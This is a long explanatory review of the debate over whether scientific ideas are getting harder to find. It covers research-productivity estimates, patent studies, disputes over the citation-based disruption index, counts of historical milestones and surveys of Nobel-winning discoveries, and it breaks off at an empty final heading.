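In the imaginary field, a steady yearly output meant a falling growth rate, and the same arithmetic affects research productivity. Suppose 100 plant breeders add two bushels per acre to a crop's yield every year. That is 4% growth when the yield is 50 bushels, but only 1% when it is 200. If we count each 1% gain as one idea, the breeders' research productivity has fallen to a quarter of what it was.

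So this way of counting makes productivity fall wherever effort and absolute gains are both steady. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their definition for convenience, and that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short reaction to the working paper, asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark. An innovation naturally adds less to the well-being of people who are already rich.

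The absolute gain per researcher is the percentage gain per researcher multiplied by the level of *A*, so if *λ* is 1, it changes in proportion to *A*^(1−*β*). Productivity falls by both measures when *β* is above 1, but when *β* is between 0 and 1, it falls in percentage terms and rises in absolute terms. The last column below converts the percentage figures of Bloom and colleagues to absolute ones by multiplying them by the growth in *A* that their estimates imply.

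| Case | Growth in effort | Productivity, counting percentage gains | *β* | Productivity, counting absolute gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930s to 2000s | 23-fold | fell 41-fold | 3.4 | fell about 13-fold |
| Corn seed, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | fell 52-fold | 7.2 | fell about 30-fold |
| Sales of listed firms, three decades | 3.8-fold | fell 9.2-fold | 1.1 | fell slightly |
| Chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | fell 18-fold | 0.2 | rose more than 150,000-fold |

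The famous chip example is the least robust. A chip researcher today adds far more transistors than one did in 1971, and output per researcher has fallen only if it is measured in doublings. The evidence from listed firms also depends almost entirely on the unit used to measure progress, but the results for corn and the US economy do not.

The economists did not measure medical progress in percentages. They counted years of life saved, because US life expectancy has risen in a nearly straight line since 1950, by 1.8 years a decade. They also counted new drugs, and research productivity fell on these measures too.

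One reason to prefer percentages in economics is that once someone finds a way to cut costs by 1%, every producer can use it, so the same idea saves more in a larger economy. But this reason concerns the value of ideas, and it doesn't show that finding a 1% improvement should take the same effort at every level of technology. Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, finds considerable agreement about what the data show, provided that results are measured this way.

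### Counting patents instead

Another weakness of the calculation is that it infers ideas from growth instead of observing them, so anything that stops a good invention from raising output looks like a failure of research. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) separately examined how much research it takes to get a patent and how much growth goes with one. They matched US patents to Census Bureau records of private employers across the country from 1977 to 2021.

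Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level by 2012–2016. A 10% increase in a firm's research spending yielded about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and 4.6% more in the 2010s. Returns within a firm still diminish, since patents rise by less than spending, but they diminish less sharply than before. Earlier economists had reported falling patents per researcher. Fort and colleagues find a similar fall in patents per dollar among publicly listed companies, whose share of US patenting is shrinking.

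The second half of the process, from patents to growth, also held up. In 1977–1982, a firm whose stock of patents grew ten percentage points faster than another's had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. By 2012–2017 the difference was 3.7 points. But the growth left over after accounting for patents and for firms' size and age rose until the early 1990s and then fell back to about its late-1970s level, so something other than firms' own patenting was holding growth down. The economists suggest one possible cause is that firms now learn less from one another's ideas.

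In Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, Karthik Tadepalli argues from an earlier version of these results that the problem is in markets, not laboratories. If plant breeders kept producing better seeds but farmers did not buy them, he writes, yields would stagnate, and the method of Bloom and colleagues would show the breeders' research becoming less productive.

This is a fair objection to measuring crop research by the harvests of actual farms, and to using total factor productivity. It is a weak objection to the results for chips and drugs, because transistor counts measure what engineers can build, and a new drug is counted when it is approved, before anyone has tried to sell it.

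Patent counts are also a flawed measure of ideas. Firms keep many inventions secret, and most patents are worth little. The number granted also depends on the law and on how strict the patent office is. Fort and colleagues tried to correct for quality by counting citations from other firms' patents and by counting breakthroughs, meaning patents whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.

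Citations per research dollar rose and then levelled off. Breakthroughs per dollar surged during the personal computer and internet boom, then fell sharply, and ended somewhat above where they started. Tadepalli, using the earlier draft, reported that they had tripled. Breakthroughs per dollar are weak evidence of a lasting trend, because the result changed so much between drafts and depends so heavily on a single boom.

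The link between patents and sales is some evidence that patents still represent new knowledge. It is not conclusive, because a patent can raise its owner's sales by drawing customers from a rival, without adding to what people know. Fort and colleagues also concede that the ideas that matter most for growth may go unpatented and could be getting harder to find.

The two groups of economists disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because they calculate different ratios. Fort and colleagues divide the number of new patents by effort, while Bloom and colleagues divide a growth rate by effort. In the imaginary field, those two ratios fell by very different amounts. Real US research spending roughly tripled over the period that Fort and colleagues studied. They report that the growth rate of the country's patent stock also rose, with large swings. That growth rate would have had to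 triple as well for research productivity to stay constant by Bloom and colleagues' standard.

The deflators also differ, but this does not explain the disagreement. Fort and colleagues adjusted research spending for consumer prices, not wages. Graduates' pay has generally risen faster than prices, so dividing spending by wages would probably make the rise in patents per unit of effort even larger.

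### Whether better methods keep up

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find in the economists' sense. But he argues in *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* that people also get better at finding them and put more total effort into it, so the growth rate depends on the balance between rising difficulty and these gains. If only difficulty mattered, progress would have been fastest among hunter-gatherers, who had all the easy discoveries left to make, but it has accelerated over the long run. Crawford regards the slower growth of the past fifty years as an aberration that this balance only partly explains, and he sees no reason for the long-run acceleration to end.

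In the idea production function, growth speeds up when *λ* times the growth rate of research effort is greater than *β* times the growth rate of technology, and slows down when it is smaller. The second term is the rate at which new ideas get harder to find. For the United States since the 1930s, with *λ* set to 1, the first term is 4.3% a year and the second is about 5.3%, so growth has slowed.

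Measured research productivity has fallen even though it includes the gains from computers, new instruments and other better methods. Crawford's optimism is therefore justified only if total research effort grows faster or methods improve more quickly than they did in the twentieth century. If the US value of *β* held for the whole world, the recent 4.4% annual growth in the number of researchers would sustain technology growth of about 1.3% a year, with no acceleration.

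## Measuring how far new work breaks with old

Measures such as transistor counts and crop yields exist for only a few fields, and they cannot show whether a new result replaced older ideas or added to them. But almost every paper and patent has citations. In 2017 Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith used citations between patents to build the disruption index, also called the CD index. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans applied it to scientific papers in 2019. The reasoning is that if a paper makes its own sources obsolete, later authors will cite the paper and stop citing the sources.

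### How the index works

To score a paper, researchers look at what others publish in the following years, often the next five, and count three groups:

- *F* is the number of later papers that cite the scored paper but none of its sources.
- *B* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its sources.
- *R* is the number that cite at least one of the sources but not the paper.

The index is

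*D* = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*).

If 6 later papers cite the work without its sources, 2 cite both, and 2 cite only the sources, the score is (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4. Scores range from −1, when every later paper counted cites the work together with its sources, to 1, when every one cites the work alone. *R*, the number of papers that cite only the sources, appears only in the denominator, so a larger *R* brings the score closer to zero. If *R* were 72 instead of 2, the score would be 4 / 80 = 0.05, even though later papers had cited the work itself in the same way.

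Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, give scores for some well-known papers. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, since it replaced rival models such as Linus Pauling's triple helix. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper on calculating electronic structure scores −0.22, because it built on theorems that people went on citing. David Baltimore's 1970 paper on RNA viruses scores −0.55. All three papers led to Nobel Prizes, so a low score does not mean a paper was unimportant.

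A paper's score also depends on which earlier work it cites. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) finds that the index mainly captures whether a paper displaces its most-cited source, as light bulbs displaced candles. An excellent paper that cites a classic will score close to zero if other papers keep citing the classic.

If a paper has no recorded references, later papers have none of its sources to cite, so *B* and *R* are both zero and the formula becomes *F* / *F*. The paper gets the maximum score of 1 if it has been cited even once, and its score is undefined otherwise. A note with no references and one citation therefore scores higher than Watson and Crick's paper. The same thing happens to a paper that did cite earlier work if the database has lost its reference list.

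### The 2023 finding

Park and colleagues calculated five-year scores for 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 in the commercial database Web of Science, and for 3.9 million US patents from 1976 to 2010. They repeated the main analysis on four other collections totaling 20 million papers. Average scores fell in every broad field. The table gives the fields with the smallest and largest percentage falls.

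| Group | Average at start | Average in 2010 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, social sciences | 0.52 (1945) | 0.04 | 91.9% |
| Papers, physical sciences | 0.36 (1945) | 0 | 100% |
| Patents, computers and communications | 0.30 (1980) | 0.06 | 78.7% |
| Patents, drugs and medicine | 0.38 (1980) | 0.03 | 91.5% |

The declines were steepest in the early years, and the decline for patents began to level off between 2000 and 2005. Because the trend was so similar across fields, Park and colleagues doubted that scientists were running out of easy discoveries, which would probably happen at different times in different fields. But we would also expect a similar decline in every field if record-keeping or citation habits had changed.

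"Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time" also looks for this trend in the language of paper titles. Titles in the 1950s often used verbs such as "produce" and "measure", while by 2010 "improve" and "enhance" were more common. The number of different words in titles, divided by the total number of words, fell by 76.5% to 88% depending on the field. This ratio is weak evidence because it tends to fall as the number of titles grows, since each new title mostly repeats words already in use.

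Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive works stayed nearly flat for decades, while the total number of papers and patents rose sharply. They sorted works with positive scores into four bands and found these flat counts in the bands above 0.25. The fields that produced the highly disruptive works changed a good deal over that time.

### Missing references

In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argued that gaps in the databases had produced the decline. They noticed that a bug in the plotting software had left the highest scores out of two of the 2023 paper's graphs. The graphs omitted 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1, but the averages still included them. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became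 much smaller for patents.

The Web of Science data did not show which papers lacked references, so Holst and colleagues used SciSciNet, a free database. There, 97% of the papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references. The researchers looked up the originals for random samples of these papers and of the corresponding patents, and found that 93% of the sampled papers and 98% of the sampled patents did cite earlier work.

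Such errors could cause the average score to decline even if the research didn't change. Suppose that papers with proper records average 0.02 every year, while entries that have lost their references score 1. If 40% of the entries for an early year have lost their references, the average for that year is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.02, or about 0.41. If only 3% of the entries for a later year have lost theirs, the average is about 0.05, almost 90% lower.

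In the Web of Science data, papers with a score of 1 made up 4.3% of the total, so they added 0.043 to the overall average. Park and colleagues later gave that average as 0.040, which means all the other papers together averaged roughly zero.

Holst and colleagues also reanalysed a check from the 2023 paper, in which Park and colleagues randomly shuffled citations while keeping each paper's number of references and citations. The average score fell over time in the shuffled data almost exactly as it did in the real data. Papers with no references kept their score of 1, because shuffling cannot give them any.

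### Longer reference lists

Scores could also fall in a perfect database. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, point out that reference lists have grown much longer. The average article in Nature had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. They rewrite the index as

*D* = [(*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B*)] / [1 + *R* / (*F* + *B*)].

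The numerator lies between −1 and 1, but the denominator has no upper limit. In the earlier example, the numerator is 0.5 and the denominator is 1.25, so the score is 0.4. When a paper cites more sources, more later papers cite those sources but not the paper itself, so *R* rises and the score shrinks towards zero.

A long reference list also makes it more likely that a later paper citing the work will cite one of its sources too, which moves the later paper from *F* to *B*. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) measured the combined effect in 47 million papers. The average score fell steeply as reference lists grew, turned negative at about 11 references, was lowest at about 30 and then levelled off near zero. They saw the same pattern when they shuffled the citations at random.

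Huang and Xie studied team size, not the trend over time, and their result is disputed. In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026), Lin, Yang and Wu report no consistent link between scores and the length of the reference list in 9.4 million articles. But in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (2026), Zhou, Zhang and Bi found that papers with longer lists tend to score lower, using 10.7 million papers from another database.

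Petersen and colleagues then estimated the trend in 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, allowing for the length of reference lists and other changes. They found a trend "at the level of noise", with a slight rise after 2005. This is good evidence that little changed in those twenty years, but most of the fall that Park and colleagues reported happened earlier.

### What is left of the decline

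In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied to Holst and colleagues by repeating the analysis with their critics' methods. They took the scores in SciSciNet, left out every paper without references, and ranked the rest from 0 to 100. Between 1945 and 2010 the average rank fell by 15.5 points. They also ran their critics' statistical model, which has a separate term for works without references, on their original data. Scores still fell by 0.082 for papers and by 0.155 for patents.

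They also had strong objections to their critics' data. The share of works without references was about three times as large in SciSciNet as in Web of Science. About a fifth of the entries they could check were editorials, obituaries, book reviews and even children's books rather than research. Of the 100 papers whose originals Holst and colleagues had looked up, 48 were also in Web of Science, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. The sample therefore does not show how many of the 972,161 Web of Science papers are errors.

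Some of those papers may really have had no references. Park and colleagues list famous examples, including Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper on quantum mechanics and Dennis Gabor's on holography. They argue that removing all such works would exclude some of the most original research. But editorials and faulty records can also lack references, so giving the maximum score to everything without them is hard to defend.

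Their reply shows that a decline remains, but it is much smaller than in the headline figures. The original averages fell by 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences, so a fall of 0.082 is about a fifth as large. For patents, about half of the original fall remains. The comparison is rough because the model also adjusts for other things, including the number of references. It assumes each extra reference has the same effect, but Huang and Xie found that the effect is steep at first and then levels off. Part of the remaining 0.082 could therefore still come from longer reference lists.

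Ranks make the remaining decline look larger than raw scores do. Most scores are very close to zero, so a tiny difference can move a paper past millions of others. Petersen and colleagues cite the 2001 paper on the human genome, which was in the bottom 6% with a score of only −0.017. Statistical significance is little help in judging the size of the decline, because with more than 20 million papers even a trivial trend will be significant.

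Park and colleagues also answered the point about shuffled citations. They used a version of the index without *R*, which declined in the real data but stayed flat in the shuffled data. The flat line was almost inevitable, because after shuffling hardly any later papers cite both a paper and one of its sources, so *B* is close to zero and this version of the index is close to 1 in every year.

Nature published both the criticism and the reply on 12 August 2026. Holst and colleagues had given their paper a more cautious title, in which dataset artefacts "can partially drive" the measured decline. But Vincent Ginis, who led the work, said in a statement from VUB, their university in Brussels, that almost the entire decline disappears after correction. He added that this does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking. Park and colleagues had acknowledged the plotting error in a footnote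 to their 2025 reply, but said that it affected only the two graphs. In a statement from INSEAD, his business school, Park said that the remaining decline was as large as the difference in score between a Nobel laureate's paper and an average one.

The two groups still disagree about the Web of Science data, which are not openly available. The Economist reports that Holst and his colleagues say they reconstructed the original analysis, while Funk says they did it improperly.

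### Whether a high score means disruption

Park's comparison with Nobel laureates depends on the index being able to pick out their work. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 592 papers that had won major prizes or appeared on lists of breakthroughs. They calculated how often a celebrated paper scored higher than another paper chosen at random. A useless index would give 50%. The standard index averaged 47% across five lists, with 53% for Nobel papers and 25% for Science magazine's breakthroughs of the year. Citation counts averaged 95%.

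As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, this test is somewhat unfair to the index, because prizes reward influence and, as Baltimore's paper shows, influential work need not displace its sources. Still, if Nobel papers outscore ordinary ones barely more often than chance, a decline equal to the average gap between them is hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues also tried seven other versions of the index, but none met both of their main requirements, which were to beat chance and to add something useful to a citation count.

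Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, doubt that citations can reveal disruption at all. They note that a paper with only three relevant later papers scores 0.33 if two cite it but not its sources and the third cites both. They also reanalysed another team's figures by country and found that Iraq and Nigeria had the highest shares of papers with positive scores, at 57.5% and 56%, compared with 26.9% for China. One possible explanation is that authors in small research systems replace international references with local ones.

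People may also cite a paper without its sources because they are using it as a tool. Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, separate these citations from citations to work that founds a line of research. They call a citation generalizing if the citing paper cites neither the work's sources nor any later papers that built on the work, and foundational if the citing paper cites more of those later papers than sources. They found that about 74% of the citations that count as disruptive were generalizing.

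The average share of a paper's citations that were foundational fell from 5.9% in 1950 to 2.5% in 1990. The generalizing share also fell in those years, but then rose from 21.8% in 1991 to 38.2% in 2024. Fang and Evans conclude that innovation has moved from within disciplines to the connections between them. The figures alone don't establish this, since reviews and software also collect many generalizing citations. But the results suggest that a single disruption score combines two trends that have recently diverged.

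### The inventory of 105 studies

Park and colleagues also point to the number of studies with findings like theirs. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies with information about trends in disruptiveness, most of which report a decline. The studies cover papers, patents, court cases, consumer products, music and art.

Counting these studies overstates how much independent evidence there is. Park, Leahey and Funk wrote the inventory with two others, and the five found studies mainly by collecting everything that cited four earlier papers, including the disputed 2023 paper and the one that introduced the index. They included studies that reported a trend only in passing, which reduces the risk of finding only researchers who set out to show a decline. But most researchers who cite those four papers use the same index, and if longer reference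 lists lower the score, they lower it in every study that uses it. Many of the studies also share data. In the inventory, 20 use Microsoft Academic Graph and seven use SciSciNet, which is derived from it.

The inventory is also generous in what it classifies as evidence of decline. It includes Holst and colleagues because their statistical model still shows a significant downward trend. It also includes Fang and Evans, although they say that their findings challenge the story of declining innovation. Some other entries do not measure a trend in disruption. One study found that research teams include fewer newcomers than before and that newcomers are associated with higher scores, and the inventory lists this as consistent with a decline.

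The studies that avoid citations are more useful, because missing references cannot affect them. Bowen and colleagues analysed the wording of US patents and found that by 2010 average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak. Other researchers also found declines when they compared the features of 4,114 car models, the specifications of 12,554 mobile products, the sound of 27,352 songs in the Brazilian style forró, and images of Japanese woodblock prints.

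But the studies of products and art have a weakness similar to that of the citation studies. The earliest items in a collection have few or no predecessors in it, so they can easily look like a break with the past. The study of mobile products found that each company's first product lines scored highest, which could reflect real originality or this effect. And even if forró became less inventive after the 1960s, we could infer little about physics from that.

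Other measures show different trends from the citation index. One study in the inventory compared the index with a measure of breakthroughs based on the wording of patents, and found that the index fell steadily while the text-based measure rose and fell with the economy. Similarly, the breakthrough patents that Fort and colleagues counted surged during the internet boom. James Bessen found that rivals displaced the leading firms in their industries increasingly often from 1970 until the late 1990s, while the scores of papers and patents were falling, and much less often after that.

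The inventory also lists several exceptions:

- In artificial intelligence, the average rank of papers fell from 1950 to 2014 and then rose as deep learning spread. A study of AI patents up to 2020 found a decline over the last two decades.
- The number of highly disruptive US patents recovered after 2008, especially in information technology. The same study added references to patents from before 1976, which the usual data leave out, and found a more modest overall decline.
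- Scores rose in fetal surgery, and economics papers that used machine learning became more disruptive after 2010.

Wu and colleagues argue that these exceptions make a purely mechanical explanation unlikely, since an artefact would affect all fields alike. But an artefact could affect fields differently, because record-keeping and citation habits vary between them. A young field also has a small literature to cite, which could raise its scores even if its work is not especially original. The rise in AI's scores after 2014 is harder to explain this way, because the field already had decades of papers.

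### A falling average with a constant number

The average score can fall even if the number of highly disruptive papers stays the same. Suppose 10,000 such papers appear every year while the total number of papers grows from 100,000 to one million. Their share falls from 10% to 1%, and the average score falls too if the additional papers score close to zero. Several studies in the inventory describe a similar pattern. One, covering 41 million papers, found that the share with positive scores fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers remained stable. Another attributed the decline in patents' scores to a "dilution effect".

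If dilution alone explains why the average paper has become less disruptive, the field still produces at least as much disruptive work each year as it did before. The amount of disruptive work per researcher depends on where the extra papers come from. If the same researchers are splitting their work into more papers, the number of disruptive papers per researcher has not changed. If the extra papers come from additional researchers, that number has fallen.

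Splitting papers is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the number of researchers has grown too. At the recent worldwide rate, it would double every 16 years and grow more than 13-fold in sixty years. If the number of highly disruptive papers stayed constant, the number per researcher would then fall to less than a thirteenth of what it was. Rescher's law predicts the same pattern for first-rate results, with exponentially growing effort producing a steady number each year.

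The number of disruptive papers may not be able to grow as fast as the number of researchers, however good they are. A paper scores highly when later work cites it instead of its predecessors, and a field has only so many central ideas to replace. Ten times as many chemists could not have replaced phlogiston ten times, though they could have solved more problems within the new system. Most of that work, which Kuhn called normal science, would have scored low. A fall in disruptive papers per researcher is therefore weaker evidence of a slowdown than a fall in new drugs or in years of life saved, which don't have this limit.

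The constant number is uncertain. Longer reference lists make it harder for a paper to score above 0.25, so a flat count above that line could hide a real increase. The 2023 count also included works with no recorded references, and faulty records could have distorted the trend in either direction.

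## Counting milestones and asking scientists

Citations show how later authors used a piece of work, which is only an indirect guide to its importance. Historians and scientists can judge importance directly. Researchers can count the important events in a history of science and technology, then divide the count by population or time. They can also ask scientists which of two discoveries was more important.

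### Innovations per head

*A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005) argued that innovation peaked in the nineteenth century. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, started from 8,583 events listed in a history of science and technology by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. He took the 7,198 events since the Dark Ages and divided the number in each year by the world's population. The curve he fitted to the results peaks in 1873 and falls throughout the twentieth century. US patents per resident peaked in 1916.

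The yearly number of events about doubled between 1873 and the early 2000s, while the number per person fell by more than half. Huebner's curve gives about 16 events a year per billion people in 1873, or roughly 22 in total for the world population of the time. The New Scientist article *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005) reports seven per billion for the early 2000s, which makes more than 40 a year. Most of the additional people were not researchers, and Huebner concedes that many lived in poor countries that contributed little to new technology.

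Huebner also concluded that the world had reached 85% of the technology that is economically feasible, and would reach 95% in 2038. The evidence for such a limit is weak, because he fitted a bell-shaped curve, which must eventually fall to zero and therefore implies a finite total whatever the data. Events per person would also fall if a growing population produced a steady 40 events a year, but that rate could continue forever. Huebner suggested that the limit might instead lie in the human brain, and that artificial intelligence might help to overcome it.

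Adler collected several replies. The inventor Ray Kurzweil called the list of events arbitrary. John Smart, who ran a think tank on accelerating change, accepted the finding but thought that innovation was becoming harder to see. For example, a modern car looks familiar, but its design and production depend on much new computation. Huebner answered that if the people who chronicle technology do not notice something, "then it is probably a minor event."

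Huebner's answer holds only if chroniclers apply the same standard to every period. Bunch and Hellemans list 37 separate space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, which suggests that they used a lower standard for recent events. Huebner points out that removing such entries would make the decline steeper.

Smart also disputed the patent figures. He reported that patents per head had climbed back to 95% of their peak, in a passage quoted in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (stbalbach, 2005), a discussion on the website MetaFilter. Huebner's graph, which ended with the average for the 1990s, already showed an upswing. In *Discussion of Huebner Article* (2005), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis described the issue more narrowly, as a decline in innovators as a share of the world's population. That share could fall without technology approaching any limit.

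Other historians' choices of milestones support Huebner's curve. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports a correlation of 0.865 between the curve and counts from Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. But historians who learn from the same books may overlook the same things, and a much larger list gives a different result.

Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, used language models to find 54,079 technological innovations in English Wikipedia, up to 1999. Innovations per head rose steadily in the United States for two centuries, with no peak around 1916. They stagnated in Britain and fell in Germany and France after the Second World War. Part of the American rise may come from using Wikipedia as the source. Unlike a printed history, it has no page limit, and its volunteers may write more readily about the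 products of their own lifetimes.

### Milestones that come faster and faster

Kurzweil uses milestones to argue that progress is accelerating. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) explains his "law of accelerating returns": each technology improves quickly and then levels off, but a new one takes over and builds on it, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. Kurzweil extends the pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to a "singularity" in the mid-2040s, when he expects human and artificial intelligence to merge.

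His "Countdown to Singularity" chart shows how long ago each milestone happened and how many years passed before the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step is a tenfold change. The milestones fall close to a straight line, and the gaps between them get shorter towards the present. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* compares the chart with a similar one by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov.

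Some of Kurzweil's charts use data that Modis assembled. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) pooled 302 dates from thirteen lists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's and one by a Nobel laureate in chemistry. He grouped them into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that all 28 were equally important. Under these assumptions, halving the time until the next milestone doubles the complexity added.

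Modis and Kurzweil drew opposite conclusions from these milestones. Modis fitted both an exponential curve, which keeps accelerating, and a logistic curve, which slows after its midpoint. He preferred the logistic curve and concluded that change had been fastest around 1990.

The evidence for that slowdown comes largely from one gap, the most recent. The last five milestones fall 539, 223, 100, 50 and 5 years before 2000, so the gaps between them are 316, 123, 50 and 45 years. On the exponential curve, each gap is a little under half the previous one, so the last should have been about 23 years. Modis had added his own list to the pool because the other lists neglected the twentieth century, and each milestone in the last hundred years had only one entry. Whether the data show acceleration or slowdown depends heavily on a few recent dates that he chose himself.

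*Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) noted that the exponential curve had predicted five new milestones between 2009 and 2021, and that none had happened. Modis's logistic curve predicted the next one in 2033. But *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone, a decade ahead of that forecast. It also restricted the data to human history and added 25 milestones supplied by ChatGPT. There is no fixed rule for what counts as a milestone, so a missed forecast cannot clearly disprove either curve.

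### How a steady record can produce both trends

Suppose people have made exactly one important invention every ten years for the past 10,000 years. A historian with room for seven of them chooses more from recent times, because they are better documented and more familiar:

| Invention made (years ago) | Years until the next one on the list |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7,000 |
| 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 700 |
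| 300 | 200 |
| 100 | 70 |
| 30 | 20 |
| 10 | – |

Each gap is about 70% of the invention's age, so the points form an almost straight line on Kurzweil's scales. Progress seems to accelerate sharply up to the present, although its pace has never changed. A historian using the same method a thousand years ago would have found a similar line leading to 1026.

The list need not be this regular. The gap after an invention made 5,000 years ago cannot be longer than 5,000 years, and it will not be much shorter if the list has only a few entries from each span of time. Evenly spaced milestones would give a flat line, so the chart does show that the list becomes more crowded towards the present, but it cannot show whether this is because progress is faster or because historians know more about recent times.

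Huebner's method divides inventions by population, so it shows a decline for the same steady record. The world had about 1.6 billion people in 1900 and 6.1 billion in 2000. Ten inventions a century is therefore 6.2 per billion people in 1900 and 1.6 in 2000. If historians have yet to recognise two of the latest ten, the figure for 2000 drops to 1.3, almost 80% lower than the figure for 1900.

Both effects probably influence the real lists. Sagan compressed the history of the universe into a one-year calendar, in which a second stands for about 500 years. Modis noticed that Sagan seemed to choose events to fill each of the last few seconds. Modis then sorted his pooled dates into periods that grow longer further back in time, sized so that each held one cluster of events. This makes the older milestones further apart. Late recognition is less likely to explain most of Huebner's decline, which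 began in the nineteenth century, but population growth has a large effect throughout.

The choice of starting point also matters. Kurzweil measures time backwards from the present, which makes recent events stand out. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) describes a slowdown in cosmic development over the first few billion years after the Big Bang.

### Asking scientists to compare discoveries

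Patrick Collison, a technology entrepreneur, and Michael Nielsen, a physicist, asked scientists to compare the importance of Nobel Prize-winning discoveries and published the results in The Atlantic in 2018. For physics, 93 researchers from leading university departments judged 1,370 pairs of discoveries (method quoted in Nanopolitan, 2018). A researcher might be asked, for example, whether the discovery of the neutron was more important than that of the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang.

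Collison and Nielsen dated each discovery by the decade when it was made, not by the year of the prize. A decade's score is the probability that scientists would prefer a randomly chosen discovery from that decade to one from another decade. If the comparisons were spread evenly over the nine decades from the 1900s to the 1980s, each decade was in about 300 of them, enough to keep random variation in the answers fairly small. But each decade has only a handful of prizewinning discoveries, so one or two exceptional ones can change its score.

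Clancy reports in *Science is getting harder* that the results differ between fields. Physicists gave their highest ratings to work from the 1910s to the 1930s, when quantum mechanics took shape, and broadly preferred earlier work to later work. In chemistry and medicine, work from the second half of the century rated higher than work from the first, with no clear trend within the second half. The survey therefore supports a decline in the best work only in physics.

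Clancy argues that even a level trend is a bad sign, because the number of scientists and papers grew so much. If a later period produced ten times as many discoveries, each with the same chance of being great, its best discovery should beat the earlier period's best ten times out of eleven. Level scores therefore suggest that the average candidate has become less impressive or that prize committees miss more of the best work, but they don't show that fewer great discoveries happen each year.

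The judges may also favour older work. Physicists spend years learning quantum mechanics and use it every day, while a discovery from the 1980s has had less time to prove useful. A preference of 60% to 40% also doesn't show how much more important the favoured discoveries are.

### What the Nobel Prize leaves out

The survey stopped at the 1980s because Collison and Nielsen thought there were too few prizes for later work, which they considered a further sign of decline. Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018) quotes their count of three prizewinning discoveries made since 1990, which UnHerd explains is for physics. That count is too low, since by 2018 the physics prize had gone to at least five such discoveries: a new state of matter called a Bose–Einstein condensate (1995), the accelerating expansion of the universe and the ability of neutrinos to change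 type (both 1998), graphene (2004) and gravitational waves (2015).

Scientists do wait longer for prizes than they used to, however. Clancy finds that before the 1970s about 90% of the prizewinning papers in physics, chemistry and medicine were less than twenty years old when they won. By 2015 the share was about half.

Longer waits could mean either that recent work is weaker or that there is more good work than the committees can reward. Suppose a field makes two prizeworthy discoveries a year and the committee honours one, always the oldest one waiting. After forty years it will be honouring work that is twenty years old. Clancy doubts that committees work through a backlog like this, since the main discoveries behind CRISPR gene editing were honoured in 2020, less than a decade after they were made. But committees could honour some discoveries early and still have a backlog of others.

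No more than three people can share a Nobel science prize. Thousands of physicists built and operated the machines that detected the Higgs boson, according to Physics World. The limit may make committees slower to reward work by large teams, or lead them to honour a few people for a result that many produced.

The Nobel Prizes also leave out whole fields, including mathematics, computer science and geology. Another Physics World article notes the argument that the physics prize has neglected most of geophysics, astrophysics and mathematical physics. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, won the physics prize in 2024. If talented people moved from physics into computing, the survey could show physics declining even if science as a whole was not.

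Some indicators of progress can be measured without a list of great events or a panel of judges. One, included in Tyler Cowen and Ben Southwood's 2019 review of evidence on scientific progress, is growth in GDP, the total value of what an economy produces. GDP includes improvements that no historian has noticed, if people pay for them, but it also depends on investment, education and the number of people in work.

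Clancy describes a more direct measure of research. The information scientist Staša Milojević took 10,000 phrases from paper titles in each year and counted how many were distinct. The number generally rose through the twentieth century, but the rise slowed after the 1970s and eventually stopped. This suggests that research has stopped expanding into more topics, though scientists can also make progress by studying the same topics in greater depth.

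### What a careful count needs

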